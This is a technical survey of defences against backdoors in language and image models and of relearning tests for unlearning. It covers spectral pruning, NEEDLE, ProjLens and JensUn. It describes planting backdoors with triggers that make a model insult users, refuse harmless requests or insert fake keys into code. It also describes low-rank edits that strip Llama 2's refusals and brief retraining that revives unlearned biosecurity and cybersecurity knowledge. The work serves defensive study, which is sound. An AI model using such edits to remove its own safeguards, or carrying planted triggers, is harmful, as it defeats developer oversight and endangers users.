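There seems to be no published experiment that removes small singular values or low-variance activation directions from a backdoored language model and reports the attack success rate, although a small one would be easy to miss. ToxScreen removed small individual weights, and Chapagain and colleagues removed whole attention heads with low variance, so neither tested removing singular values or activation directions.

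Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models*, came closest. They replaced parts of backdoored models with low-rank matrices built from the principal components of those parts' activations. The initial embedding and the feed-forward blocks in early layers mattered most for the backdoor. But they designed the replacements around the backdoor mechanism, and could use them to insert, modify or remove a backdoor. Reducing a block to a few principal components therefore doesn't necessarily remove the backdoor.

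### Pruning channels that are too strong

The most successful spectral method for image networks looks for unusually strong parts of the network, not weak ones. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) observe that a trigger is a small change to an image with a large effect on the answer. A channel that detects the trigger should therefore magnify changes in the input more than other channels do.

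The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change. For a matrix, this is the largest singular value. For channel $k$ in layer $l$, the constant is at most

$$\lVert w_k^{(l)} \rVert \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma_{\max}\big(W^{(i)}\big),$$

where $w_k^{(l)}$ holds the channel's own weights and the product covers all earlier layers. Every channel in a layer shares the same product, so the defender can ignore it and compare the channels' own weights. For a convolutional filter, the method arranges the weights as a matrix and takes its largest singular value, $s_k$. It removes the channel if

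$$s_k > \operatorname{mean}(s) + u \cdot \operatorname{sd}(s),$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the layer. Zheng and colleagues set $u$ to 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny ImageNet. In a layer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a threshold of $u = 3$ removes every channel above 1.6.

The whole procedure uses no data and took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor. The table gives the average attack success rate over seven attacks on each dataset, with accuracy on clean data in brackets.

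| Defence | Clean images used | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 98.7% (94.0%) | 97.5% (63.4%) |
| Fine-pruning | 500 or 1,000 | 39.3% (90.8%) | 47.2% (59.0%) |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 500 or 1,000 | 18.2% (92.5%) | 17.6% (60.9%) |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | 0 | 2.8% (93.4%) | 1.9% (62.4%) |

On each dataset, most of Adversarial Neuron Pruning's average comes from a single attack that still succeeded about 86% of the time. Channel Lipschitz pruning's worst result was 9.9%, against a trigger generated separately for each image. The experiments don't test removing random channels, but general damage is unlikely to cut attack success by 95 points while lowering accuracy by about one point.

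A channel can be strong by this measure and still have low activity on clean data. Before measuring a channel, the method combines its weights with the batch normalization step that follows. That step divides the channel's output by its standard deviation in training, so a channel that varied little can end up with a very high gain. The method's success therefore shows that high gain identified backdoor neurons better than low activity did in these networks, but not that those neurons are highly active.

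The method's main weakness is its threshold. The best value of $u$ was about 9 for VGG-16, an older network design, and that value did not work on other designs. The method also left an attack success rate of about 10% when the attacker poisoned only 1% of the data and kept the true labels. All the networks tested were convolutional image classifiers.

### Strong components of a fine-tuning update

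*ProjLens* (2026) examines backdoors in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. A small network called the projector converts image features into vectors that the language model takes as input. The researchers fine-tuned only the projector, with 10% as many poisoned examples as clean ones, and planted four backdoors with attack success rates of 82% to 98%.

They then applied singular value decomposition to the difference between the projector's weights before and after fine-tuning. The change was spread over many components, and no neurons served only the trigger. But the backdoor depended on a low-rank part formed by the largest components. Subtracting that part raised the model's utility score from 6.0% to 65.6%, and restoring only that part brought attack success from 0% back to 89.1%.

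The mechanism resembles that of the backdoor in the strong component of the worked example. Fine-tuning pushed the vectors for clean and triggered images in the same direction, towards the planted output. The push grew with the overall size of the image's features, which the trigger altered. In the refusal backdoor, the probability score for the planted refusal rose from 13% to 51% even on clean images, though the model still answered them normally.

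Truncation would plausibly leave this backdoor in place, but the evidence is indirect, because the largest components of the weight change may be small components of the full matrix. Subtracting the largest components of the change also requires the clean weights. A defender who has those could restore the clean projector instead, but would lose any useful skills the fine-tuning had added.

In *Plato's Form*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) also decompose a fine-tuning update, but select components by their resemblance to known backdoors instead of their size. They train pairs of models from the same starting point, one on clean data and one with a backdoor, subtract the weights of one from the other, and average such differences to form prototypes. The defence picks the prototype closest to the suspect model's update, finds the layer where the resemblance becomes pronounced, and shrinks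 the matching components from that layer up.

Against six attacks, this method reduced attack success from nearly 100% to below 10% and lowered ordinary performance by less than 3%. It requires the original model and a collection of simulated backdoors, but not the trigger or clean data for the model's task. An attack unlike any in the collection could have little in common with the prototypes.

### Refusal depends on a few directions, not weak ones

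Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, used low-rank edits to remove a behaviour that developers want to keep, the refusal of harmful requests, from Llama 2 chat models. Their method, ActSVD, decomposes a layer's outputs instead of its weights. Let $W$ be the layer's weight matrix and $X$ the activations entering the layer while the model writes its refusals. ActSVD computes the singular value decomposition of $WX$ and orders the output directions by their strength on that data. Each direction corresponds to a rank-one piece of $W$, which the researchers call a rank.

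Removing only the top safety rank, out of 4,096, cut the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six ordinary benchmarks from 58% to 38%. The direction that mattered most for refusing also mattered for everything else. To separate the two, the researchers subtracted

$$\Delta W = (I - \Pi^u)\,\Pi^s\, W,$$

where $\Pi^s$ projects onto the top output directions for refusals and $\Pi^u$ onto those for ordinary tasks. The formula takes the part of the matrix that drives refusals and keeps only what lies outside the ordinary-task directions.

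When the researchers protected the top 96 ordinary-task ranks and removed what remained of the top six safety ranks, accuracy stayed at 58%. The share of harmful requests the model did not refuse rose from zero to 71%, and reached 97% when an optimized string of text was added to the request.

These few ranks score high because they produce strong outputs on safety data, so a defender who removed only weak ranks would miss them. Removing the ranks least relevant to safety made the model slightly more resistant to attacks that change how it samples words. The experiment also shows that a low-rank edit can bring back a suppressed capability, since the model could evidently still answer harmful requests once the refusal was gone.

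Two details weaken the result. Wei and colleagues counted any response without a typical refusal phrase as a failure to refuse, so incoherent text would count too. The steady benchmark accuracy makes widespread incoherence unlikely, but those benchmarks don't test free writing. Refusal also isn't confined to the weights the researchers identified. In a related test, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples made the model fail to refuse 94% of harmful requests, and the figure was still 89% when they froze the two-thirds or so of the weights most important for safety.

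No one seems to have replicated the rank-removal experiment. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that the subspaces with a strong effect on behaviour increased usefulness and harmfulness together, and that harmful and harmless prompts activated overlapping regions. These findings agree with the damage from removing the top safety rank, but they cast doubt on how cleanly the subtraction can separate refusal from ordinary ability in other models.

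### NEEDLE: removing a direction when the trigger is known

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) presents NEEDLE, a method that combines a direction estimated from triggered inputs with protection for refusal. The defender must already have identified the trigger and know how to insert it into a prompt. The method uses the model's weights but doesn't require a clean copy of the model, the poisoned data or gradient training.

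The method has four steps:

1. Run about 100 prompts with and without the trigger, and average each layer's activations over the tokens of the response. Take the difference between the two averages, remove the part that lies along the ordinary average, and scale the result to length 1. This is the backdoor direction $b$.
2. Collect 100 pairs of refused and answered harmful requests. The average difference between them gives one refusal direction, and the three main ways in which individual pairs depart from that average give three more. These four directions form the columns of $R$.
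3. Edit the two matrices through which each layer writes to the model's running vector:

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}, \qquad u = (I - RR^\top)\,b.$$

4. Work upward from layer 12 to layer 34. After each edit, adjust the feed-forward matrix slightly to correct any drift in the refusal signals that the earlier edits caused.

The vector $u$ is the part of the backdoor direction $b$ outside the refusal subspace. Suppose a layer writes $(2, 1)$, the first coordinate is the refusal signal, and $b = (0.6, 0.8)$. The backdoor signal is the output's component along $b$, which is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$. Plain projection would change the output to $(0.8, -0.6)$, which removes the backdoor signal but also cuts the refusal signal from 2 to 0.8. NEEDLE uses $u = (0, 0.8)$ and changes the output to $(2, -1.5)$. The backdoor signal is now $1.2 - 1.2 = 0$, and the refusal signal is still 2.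 NEEDLE makes a larger edit than plain projection, and the edit grows as $b$ gets closer to the refusal subspace.

Kim and colleagues planted six backdoors in each of two chat models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. Each backdoor made the model produce an insult, refuse harmless requests, or insert a fake secret key into code. The trigger was either a nonsense word or a sentence fragment giving the current year. The table shows averages over the six backdoors. The last two columns give the change, in percentage points, in the share of harmful prompts that received a harmful response.

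| Defence | Attack success, Gemma | Attack success, Qwen | Harmful responses, Gemma | Harmful responses, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.1% | | |
| Fine-tuning on clean prompts | 69.3% | 65.4% | +1.4 | −2.4 |
| Fine-tuning on triggered prompts with normal answers | 29.4% | 29.6% | +6.0 | +3.4 |
| CROW: fine-tuning for consistency between layers | 5.0% | 63.3% | +19.8 | +3.6 |
| BD-VAX: suppressing suspicious components, then fine-tuning | 37.6% | 27.8% | +6.5 | +1.4 |
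| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 5.0% | +4.0 | −3.7 |

NEEDLE reduced the models' ability by less than 1% on average and changed their predictions on clean prompts far less than the alternatives did. It also lowered the attack success rate to 0.5% on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and to 5% and 2% on two backdoors that the researchers had planted by fine-tuning every weight.

The averages exaggerate NEEDLE's lead over fine-tuning on triggered prompts, the only other method that uses the trigger. Fine-tuning left at most 1% attack success on all eight insult and refusal backdoors, and NEEDLE beat it on only one of them. Nearly all of the gap comes from the four code backdoors, where fine-tuning left 84% to 91.5% attack success and NEEDLE left 0%. For these, NEEDLE estimated its direction from coding prompts, while fine-tuning used the same 100 general instructions as for every other attack. The code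 backdoors respond only to coding requests, so the fine-tuning may have had little effect on them.

The refusal backdoors were the hardest for NEEDLE to remove, with 11.5% and 15.5% attack success remaining on Qwen. The planted behaviour is itself a refusal, so the edit has to remove one kind of refusal while preserving another. Fine-tuning on triggered prompts removed these backdoors almost completely but weakened safety more than NEEDLE did. On the Gemma model whose refusal backdoor used the year trigger, harmful responses rose from 4.4% to 23.2% after fine-tuning and to 8.7% after NEEDLE.

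Protecting refusal matters even when the backdoor is unrelated to refusal. With Gemma's insult backdoor that used the nonsense word, the backdoored model already gave harmful responses to 47.5% of the harmful prompts. Plain removal of $b$ raised this rate by 14.0 points, compared with 5.8 for the full method. Protecting one refusal direction only reduced the increase to 11.6 points, because most of the overlap lay along the other three.

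The removed direction seems to represent the planted output more than detection of the trigger. When the researchers translated it into words, they got "stupid" and "idiot" for the insult backdoors, and "KEY" and "SECRET" for the code backdoors. On Gemma, without refusal protection, attack success was 100% after removing a direction estimated only from the last token of the prompt, and 5.5% after removing one estimated from the whole response. This fits the finding in the Gaperon models that features which detect a trigger often don't control what the trigger does.

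The results provide little evidence about whether the direction was quiet beforehand. In one middle-to-late layer of Gemma, the insult trigger moved activations by about 39 standard deviations along $b$, so activations on ordinary prompts varied little along $b$ compared with that shift. But Kim and colleagues don't report how that variation ranks against other directions, so a defender without the trigger might not have found $b$ by looking for low variance. They also didn't test the method against an attacker trying to evade it, or check whether further training restores the backdoor.

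### How the operations compare

| Operation | Needs the trigger? | Works across attacks? | Spares ability and safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting small singular values | No | Apparently untested on language-model backdoors | Ability depends on the matrix and layer; safety is at risk |
| Cutting large singular values or strong channels | No, but cutting them from an update needs the clean weights | Yes in image classifiers, with a suitable threshold | Ability mostly survives; safety untested |
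| Projecting out low-variance directions | No | Apparently untested on language-model backdoors | Can remove hard or rare skills |
| Projecting out a direction from triggered inputs | Yes | Yes, with 0% to 15.5% attack success remaining | Mostly, if the edit protects refusal |

A defender who lacks the trigger may do better with fine-tuning than with any of these edits. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) plant two backdoors of their own in a suspect model and pull the two backdoors' activations together, which tends to draw in the unknown backdoor as well. They then train the model to answer normally when their own triggers appear. Across models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average attack success rate fell to 4.4%. This is close to NEEDLE's results, though the models and attacks were different.

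None of these experiments tests whether removing the same number of random directions would affect a language-model backdoor as much. Kim and colleagues ran that kind of control only for refusal. Removing their four refusal directions from one layer of Gemma cut refusals from 95% to 18% on requests the model had previously refused. Random changes of the same size cut them to between 56% and 81%, so a sizeable part of the effect came simply from disturbing the model.

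## Relearning experiments: what survives unlearning and backdoor removal

A model that has stopped showing a behaviour may have lost it, or may still hold it in a form that its outputs don't reveal. A low attack success rate straight after a repair is consistent with both. To tell which is true, researchers train the repaired model a little more and check how much of the old behaviour comes back.

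### Facts that the retraining leaves out

Relearning experiments have difficulty distinguishing recovered knowledge from new learning. Suppose a developer removes a model's knowledge of a computer virus, and the model can answer questions about the virus again after someone fine-tunes it on an article about it. The model may have learned the answers from the article. Earlier researchers counted how many training steps the knowledge took to return, but they had no reliable standard for how few steps would suggest that it had survived removal.

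Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid the problem by using facts that don't help with one another. Knowing that Juan Carlos became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. Their test has four steps:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and split them at random into two groups, T and V.
2. Unlearn both groups.
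3. Fine-tune the model on T only.
4. Test it on V.

The retraining data contain nothing about V, so any knowledge of V the model shows must already have been in its weights. Retraining on T can restore knowledge of V because the same unlearning procedure suppressed both, and undoing the suppression for one tends to undo it for the other.

Deeb and Roger also define what complete removal would mean. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose the true year were 1949 and the model had learned that instead. After perfect unlearning, nobody could tell from the weights which of the two years the model once knew. In symbols,

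$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0,$$

where $Y$ is the true answer, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning, $U$ the unlearning procedure and $I$ the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so accuracy on V serves as a stand-in.

The test used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from its pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, questions from MMLU, and biosecurity and cybersecurity questions from the WMDP benchmark, filtered to remove overlapping questions. Each run used 628 questions for T and 157 for V. Unlearning used the facts written as plain sentences, but retraining and testing used four-option questions.

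The study compared three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the model's error on the forget set while keeping its error low on other text. RMU pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards a random vector. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. The study set each method's strength so that accuracy on material the model was meant to keep fell by no more than 5%.

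After retraining, accuracy on V was at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. This figure slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing alone gives 25%. If the original scored 68%, for example, 88% of that would be 60%, which is 81% of the way from guessing to the original score. By either measure, most of the knowledge survived unlearning. Stronger unlearning made little difference. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, retraining restored high accuracy on the historical dates.

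One experiment also controlled where the model stored the knowledge. The researchers froze the second half of the model's layers and taught it invented birthdays until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then froze the first half and ran the unlearning on the second. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on other birthdays stayed at 82%. Retraining on T quickly brought accuracy on the targeted birthdays back to 83%. The unlearning could not have erased anything from the frozen first half. It had only stopped the later layers from using what the earlier ones supplied. Nothing in this design made the first half inactive, so knowledge can disappear from a model's answers while remaining in layers that every input passes through.

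### Facts learned in fine-tuning

The results for invented birthdays were different when the researchers let all the layers take part. Most of the birthdays were still recoverable after RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, that rate corresponds to about 34% accuracy, close to the 31.2% that a model reached after retraining on T when it had never learned the birthdays.

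The researchers had first found the opposite: retraining did recover the facts when the dataset mistakenly gave some names two different birthdays. A reviewer's question led them to the mistake, and after they removed the duplicates, the recovery disappeared for those two methods. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024), a post on the study, concludes that tests on facts added by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

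The reason these facts were easier to remove is unsettled. One explanation is that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that later training easily reverses. Another, suggested by a commenter on Roger's post, is that the model has to memorize each random birthday separately, so retraining on some doesn't restore the rest. Roger finds this plausible but points out that the exact years of historical events seem almost as unrelated to one another, and retraining did restore those.

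High accuracy on V after retraining on T shows that the knowledge survived unlearning, but low accuracy doesn't show that it is gone. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on T might recover none of V. The test also can't cover skills such as programming, because nobody can split a skill into parts that don't help with one another.

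Researchers usually plant backdoors in language models by fine-tuning, so the ease of removing one may be weak evidence of how easily behaviour learned in pretraining can be removed.

### Which directions unlearning moves

Xiao and colleagues examined the geometry of the activations to find out why so much comes back. They recorded the output of the feed-forward block in each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers while the model processed the forget set, and computed the principal components of those outputs. They recorded the outputs again after unlearning and after retraining on T, and measured how far the outputs had moved along each of the original components.

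Let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be the activations of the original, unlearned and relearned models, and let $v_k$ be component $k$. The first measure is the share of the total movement that lies along one component:

$$\text{Change}_k = \frac{|\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle|}{\sum_j |\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_j\rangle|}.$$

The second is the share of that movement that relearning reverses:

$$\text{Recovery}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle}.$$

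Suppose unlearning reduces the activation along a dominant component from 10 to 2, and relearning raises it back to 9.2. Along a minor component, unlearning reduces the activation from 1 to 0.6, and relearning raises it to 0.68. The dominant component accounts for $8/8.4 = 95\%$ of the total change from unlearning, and relearning reverses 90% of that. The minor component accounts for the other 5%, and relearning reverses 20% of that.

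The real measurements followed this pattern. Unlearning mostly moved the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement, but much less of the movement along the minor components. The researchers found the same pattern with four unlearning methods, with forget sets of different sizes, and when they trained small add-on matrices instead of all the weights.

The larger change in the dominant components partly reflects the units used to measure it. Xiao and colleagues also derive this result mathematically, and in their derivation the squared movement along a component is proportional to that component's variance. On that account, unlearning changes minor components as much as dominant ones when each change is measured in the component's own standard deviations.

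The second half doesn't depend on units, since the recovery ratio compares each component with itself. For this the derivation gives

$$\text{Recovery}_k \approx 1 - \exp\!\big(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r\big),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the component's variance, $T_r$ the number of relearning steps and $c$ a constant. Take $c\,T_r = 0.03$. A component with a variance of 100 recovers $1 - e^{-3}$, or 95%. One with a variance of 1 recovers $1 - e^{-0.03}$, or 3%, and would need 100 times as many steps to reach 95%.

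The argument that fine-tuning can't change a silent neuron applies in weaker form to a barely used direction, so a deletion there should last for the same reason that a backdoor would.

The formula assumes that activations are a linear function of the weights near the starting point, and that a training step on one input shifts the activations on every other input in the same way. These assumptions hold at best in infinitely wide networks. The formula also implies that minor components eventually recover completely, so Xiao and colleagues give a separate argument for why these components might not. They expect minor components to carry details specific to individual examples, and the training signals for such details would cancel out when averaged over many examples.

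### Moving the change into minor components

If changes in minor components last longer, an unlearning method could aim for them. The researchers do this by subtracting the dominant part of the activations before they compute the unlearning error:

$$P_\perp(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \langle h, v_k\rangle\, v_k.$$

Here $v_0$ is the direction of the average activation, and the other vectors are the top $K-1$ principal components. The unlearning error depends only on what remains of the activations after these directions are removed, so the model can't reduce the error by moving activations along the dominant directions.

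One of the modified methods, MLP Breaking, trains the feed-forward blocks until their outputs on the forget set no longer point in the same general direction as the originals. Suppose an original output is $(10, 1)$, where the first component is dominant. Changing it to $(-0.1, 1)$ makes it perpendicular to the original, since $-0.1 \times 10 + 1 \times 1 = 0$. This meets the training objective even though the minor coordinate hasn't changed. With the projection, the error depends only on the minor coordinate and reaches zero only when that coordinate does.

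The researchers also combined the projection with a 2025 method by Sondej and Yang called Collapse of Irrelevant Representations, or CIR, which filters the weight updates instead of the error. In ordinary training, the update to a weight matrix is the product of the incoming activations $a$ and the error signal $g$ at the layer's output. CIR removes the main components from both before multiplying them:

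$$\Delta W = -\eta\,(P_g\, g)(P_a\, a)^\top,$$

where $P_a$ and $P_g$ are the two filters and $\eta$ sets the step size. What remains is an update that responds to what is particular about the forget set, and not to features that it shares with much other text. Xiao and colleagues suggest that CIR works by placing the change in weight directions where the relearning error is nearly flat, so that relearning moves back along them slowly.

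The table shows accuracy on held-out questions from the cybersecurity set. The original model scored 57.6%, and guessing gives 25%. SAM (sharpness-aware minimization) is a training method designed to find solutions that still work after small changes to the weights.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking, projection | 26.0% | 52.0% |
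| MLP Breaking, CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR, projection | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR, middle components removed instead | 19.6% | 36.9% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR, random directions removed instead | 19.9% | 37.6% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR, SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% |

CIR made by far the largest difference. Adding the projection to CIR lowered relearned accuracy from 37.2% to 31.6%, but the projection hardly slowed recovery when used without CIR. Removing the same number of middle components or random directions instead gave no improvement over CIR alone, so the gain came from excluding the dominant directions. Few of the experiments on pruning language models include this kind of control.

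The increase from one column to the next is a poor guide because the methods start at different levels. A model that begins at 20%, below chance, can gain five points by starting to guess. Xiao and colleagues therefore saved the models throughout unlearning and compared two with almost the same accuracy on the cybersecurity questions, 23.6% with CIR alone and 23.9% with the projection as well. Relearning raised them to 38.9% and 32.6%. On the biosecurity questions, a matched pair reached 29.6% and 25.4%. The projection still has an advantage when starting accuracy is matched, but the models with it had also trained for longer (208 steps against 96 on cybersecurity, and 231 against 154 on biosecurity), which may account for some of their durability.

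The sample is also small. The held-out fifth of the cybersecurity set has about 40 questions, so a gap of 5.6 points is little more than two questions. The effect is credible because it is consistent. The projection lowered relearned accuracy in all 12 comparisons on Llama, and it also reduced the rise in accuracy during relearning on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

SAM did better than the projection on the cybersecurity questions when each was combined with CIR (28.5% against 31.6%, from nearly the same starting point), but the projection did better on the biosecurity questions and the historical dates. SAM doesn't single out minor components of the activations, so a method can make unlearning last without explicitly choosing them.

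### Lasting changes and stored knowledge

The experiments support the paper's subtitle, "the minor components in representations matter", by showing that these components matter for durability. The experiments do not show that the knowledge itself sat in the minor components. The recovery formula contains only a variance, a number of steps and a constant, so it would give the same result if the facts were all in the dominant components.

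A change along a minor direction can also block an answer without deleting anything. Later layers may amplify a small signal, as in the earlier example of a weight matrix that multiplied a low-variance axis by 5. If unlearning disturbs that signal, the model may give a wrong answer even though the fact is still stored elsewhere. Since networks represent some hard or rare features with little variance, a minor direction may also carry knowledge other than the fact being unlearned.

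Xiao and colleagues used the components from the forget set to steer the training of a whole network, which differs from removing directions that vary little on ordinary text. They didn't test whether the minor components store the cybersecurity facts. Researchers could test this by removing those components from the original model and checking whether it loses the facts while keeping the rest of its knowledge.

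Some evidence suggests that unlearning can work by suppressing knowledge that remains in the model. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, removing a chosen direction from the activations raised some unlearned models' scores on the deleted subject. Removing control directions, including random ones, had no significant effect, and general knowledge stayed flat. Two of the unlearning methods showed no confirmed recovery. Where recovery did occur, the knowledge had evidently survived unlearning and the direction had been helping to suppress it, so removing the direction restored the capability.

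### The deepest falls and the largest recoveries

An unlearning method can score very well before relearning and poorly after it. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared 12 methods and gave 11 of the resulting Llama-3.1-8B models the same brief retraining on 50 documents from the forget set. The table shows six of these models' accuracy on the WMDP questions. Adaptive RMU is a variant of RMU. NPO, SimNPO and DPO adapt a technique for training models on human preferences, and gradient ascent raises the error on the forget set.

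| Method | Biosecurity, before and after relearning | Cybersecurity, before and after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% → 68.7% | 25.6% → 44.2% |
| RMU | 32.9% → 69.4% | 25.9% → 44.1% |
| SimNPO | 50.2% → 69.7% | 27.3% → 42.5% |
| NPO | 52.9% → 69.4% | 27.6% → 42.9% |
| DPO | 64.1% → 69.8% | 39.3% → 45.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% → 24.7% | 26.6% → 26.6% |

The original model scored 69.8% and 44.2%. After relearning, accuracy returned to about that level for all of the first five methods, so the methods that had lowered it most showed the largest recovery. Adaptive RMU, which had looked like the most thorough of the five before relearning, regained 30 points on average. DPO, which had barely worked, regained 6.

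The score stayed low after gradient ascent because the method had wrecked the model. Accuracy on general knowledge had dropped to 27%, close to guessing, and relearning raised it only to 29%. Relearning also recovered almost nothing after two other methods that damaged the whole model. A low score after relearning is therefore weak evidence that unlearning worked unless the model still functions. Even wrecking the model doesn't guarantee that the knowledge stays deleted. On another model, Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent left general knowledge accuracy at 26%, but relearning still raised the score on the deleted knowledge by 17 points.

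This retraining used documents from the forget set rather than independent facts, so some of the gain could be new learning. Most of it is unlikely to be, because training on fifty documents returned accuracy on more than 3,200 questions to its original level but no higher, which is consistent with the model recovering knowledge it already had.

Ataee and Triantafillou also looked for something inside a model that predicts how much unlearned knowledge will return. For each weight, they averaged the squared gradient of the model's error over a set of texts, which shows how sensitive the model's predictions on those texts are to that weight. They then measured how far unlearning had shifted the pattern of these values across the weights. Among the eight models that hadn't collapsed, larger shifts went with larger recoveries, with a correlation of 0.76. But three of the eight had hardly changed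 and had nothing to recover, and the published figures for the other five give a correlation of about −0.4. The measure separates models that unlearning altered from models that it didn't, which accuracy alone would also have done. The researchers don't claim that it locates knowledge, and they note that no ground truth exists for where a network stores knowledge.

### Training the model to say "No idea"

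One recent method has kept most of the deleted knowledge from returning without wrecking the model. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, present JensUn, which trains a model to answer questions from the forget set with "No idea" and to answer other questions exactly as the original would. Its distinctive feature is how it measures the distance between the model's prediction $P$ and the target $Q$. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

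$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P + Q),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the more common choice for training.

At the start, when the model gives the target word a low probability $q$, the overall size of the gradient is $2(1-q)$ for the common measure and $q(1-q)\ln\frac{1+q}{q}$ for JensUn. At $q = 1\%$, these are 1.98 and about 0.05. The common measure therefore begins with large updates that damage the model's other abilities, while JensUn begins with small ones and can run for longer.

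Singh and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 100 questions about five lesser-known historical topics, including the Cod Wars and the Salem witch trials. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on every one of many rewordings of the question, some preceded by unrelated questions and answers. The original model scored 76% and the unlearned one 0%.

They then retrained the model on two of the five topics and tested it on the 60 questions in the other three. It answered 3 (5%) after 200 steps and 9 (15%) after 1,000. In another test, they unlearned one topic of 20 questions and retrained the model on up to half of them, and it recovered at most one of the remaining answers.

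Retraining on questions that the model was meant to keep was a harder test for one version of the method:

| Method | Unlearning steps | After unlearning | After retraining on retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 200 | 2% | 53% |
| Kullback–Leibler version | 200 | 1% | 51% |
| RMU | 200 | 12% | 24% |
| JensUn | 200 | 0% | 23% |
| Kullback–Leibler version | 400 | 2% | 51% |
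| JensUn | 400 | 1% | 3% |

JensUn left much more knowledge in the model after 200 steps than after 400, but the scores before retraining did not reveal this difference. Doubling the steps made no difference to the Kullback–Leibler version, so longer unlearning helps only some methods.

These are good results, but they don't prove that the knowledge was removed. The answers are names, dates and places that a model would rarely guess, so the 9 correct answers suggest that at least some knowledge survived, though the scoring gives the model many attempts at each question. Deeb and Roger's objection to their own test also applies to the low figure. If the model learned a separate refusal for each topic, retraining on two topics might not lift the refusal on the other three. Reducing the precision of the weights has revived deleted knowledge after other unlearning methods but didn't here, which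 is evidence against the idea that a thin layer of refusal is hiding the knowledge.

JensUn doesn't direct its changes into low-variance directions, and Singh and colleagues didn't measure where they ended up. They may have landed there anyway.

### Backdoors that come back

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran the equivalent test on image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They planted four kinds of backdoor, including BadNets and Blended, in networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They then applied five defences, including Adversarial Neuron Pruning, and retrained the repaired networks for a few passes over a small set of images, most of them clean and a few triggered.

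Triggered images can teach a network a backdoor from scratch, so this design needs a safeguard other than the split between T and V. Min and colleagues applied the same retraining to networks that had never had a backdoor. The attack success rate on those networks stayed low, so the retraining was too slight to plant a new backdoor.

In the repaired networks, by contrast, attack success rose rapidly again after each of the five defences had reduced it to a very low level. It recovered by about 82% on average after Adversarial Neuron Pruning, and by about 85% after FST, a defence based on fine-tuning. Altering the input images could also reactivate backdoors without changing the repaired network's weights.

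Pruning therefore disabled the backdoor without removing all of it, and enough remained elsewhere in the network for a few examples to rebuild it. Retraining may also have put some of the pruned neurons back to use, but the networks that had never been backdoored had all their neurons available and still didn't learn the trigger. Most of the experiments on image networks report low attack success after pruning, but this is weak evidence that the pruned neurons contained the whole backdoor.

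One repair did last. It fine-tuned the network on images with the real trigger and their correct labels, which requires knowing the trigger. To find out why it held, Min and colleagues blended the weights of each repaired network with those of the backdoored one it came from:

$$W(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,W_{\text{repaired}} + \alpha\,W_{\text{backdoored}}.$$

As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the network moves in a straight line from the repaired weights to the backdoored ones. The repair that used the real trigger left the network far from the point on this line where the backdoor starts to work. The other defences left it much closer to that point, so a little retraining was enough to restore the backdoor.

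Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, is meant to reach that distance without the real trigger. The defender first reconstructs images that act like triggered ones. At each training step, the method computes the update on a blend of the repaired and backdoored weights, where the backdoor is partly active again, and applies that update to the repaired network. This should keep the network safe even if some of the old weights return. Min and colleagues report that attack success stayed low after retraining across a range of settings, with good accuracy on clean images. The method doesn't require finding the neurons or directions that carry the backdoor, but it depends on how closely the reconstructed images match the attacker's trigger.

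## Noise, quantization and fine-tuning as probes for suppressed capabilities

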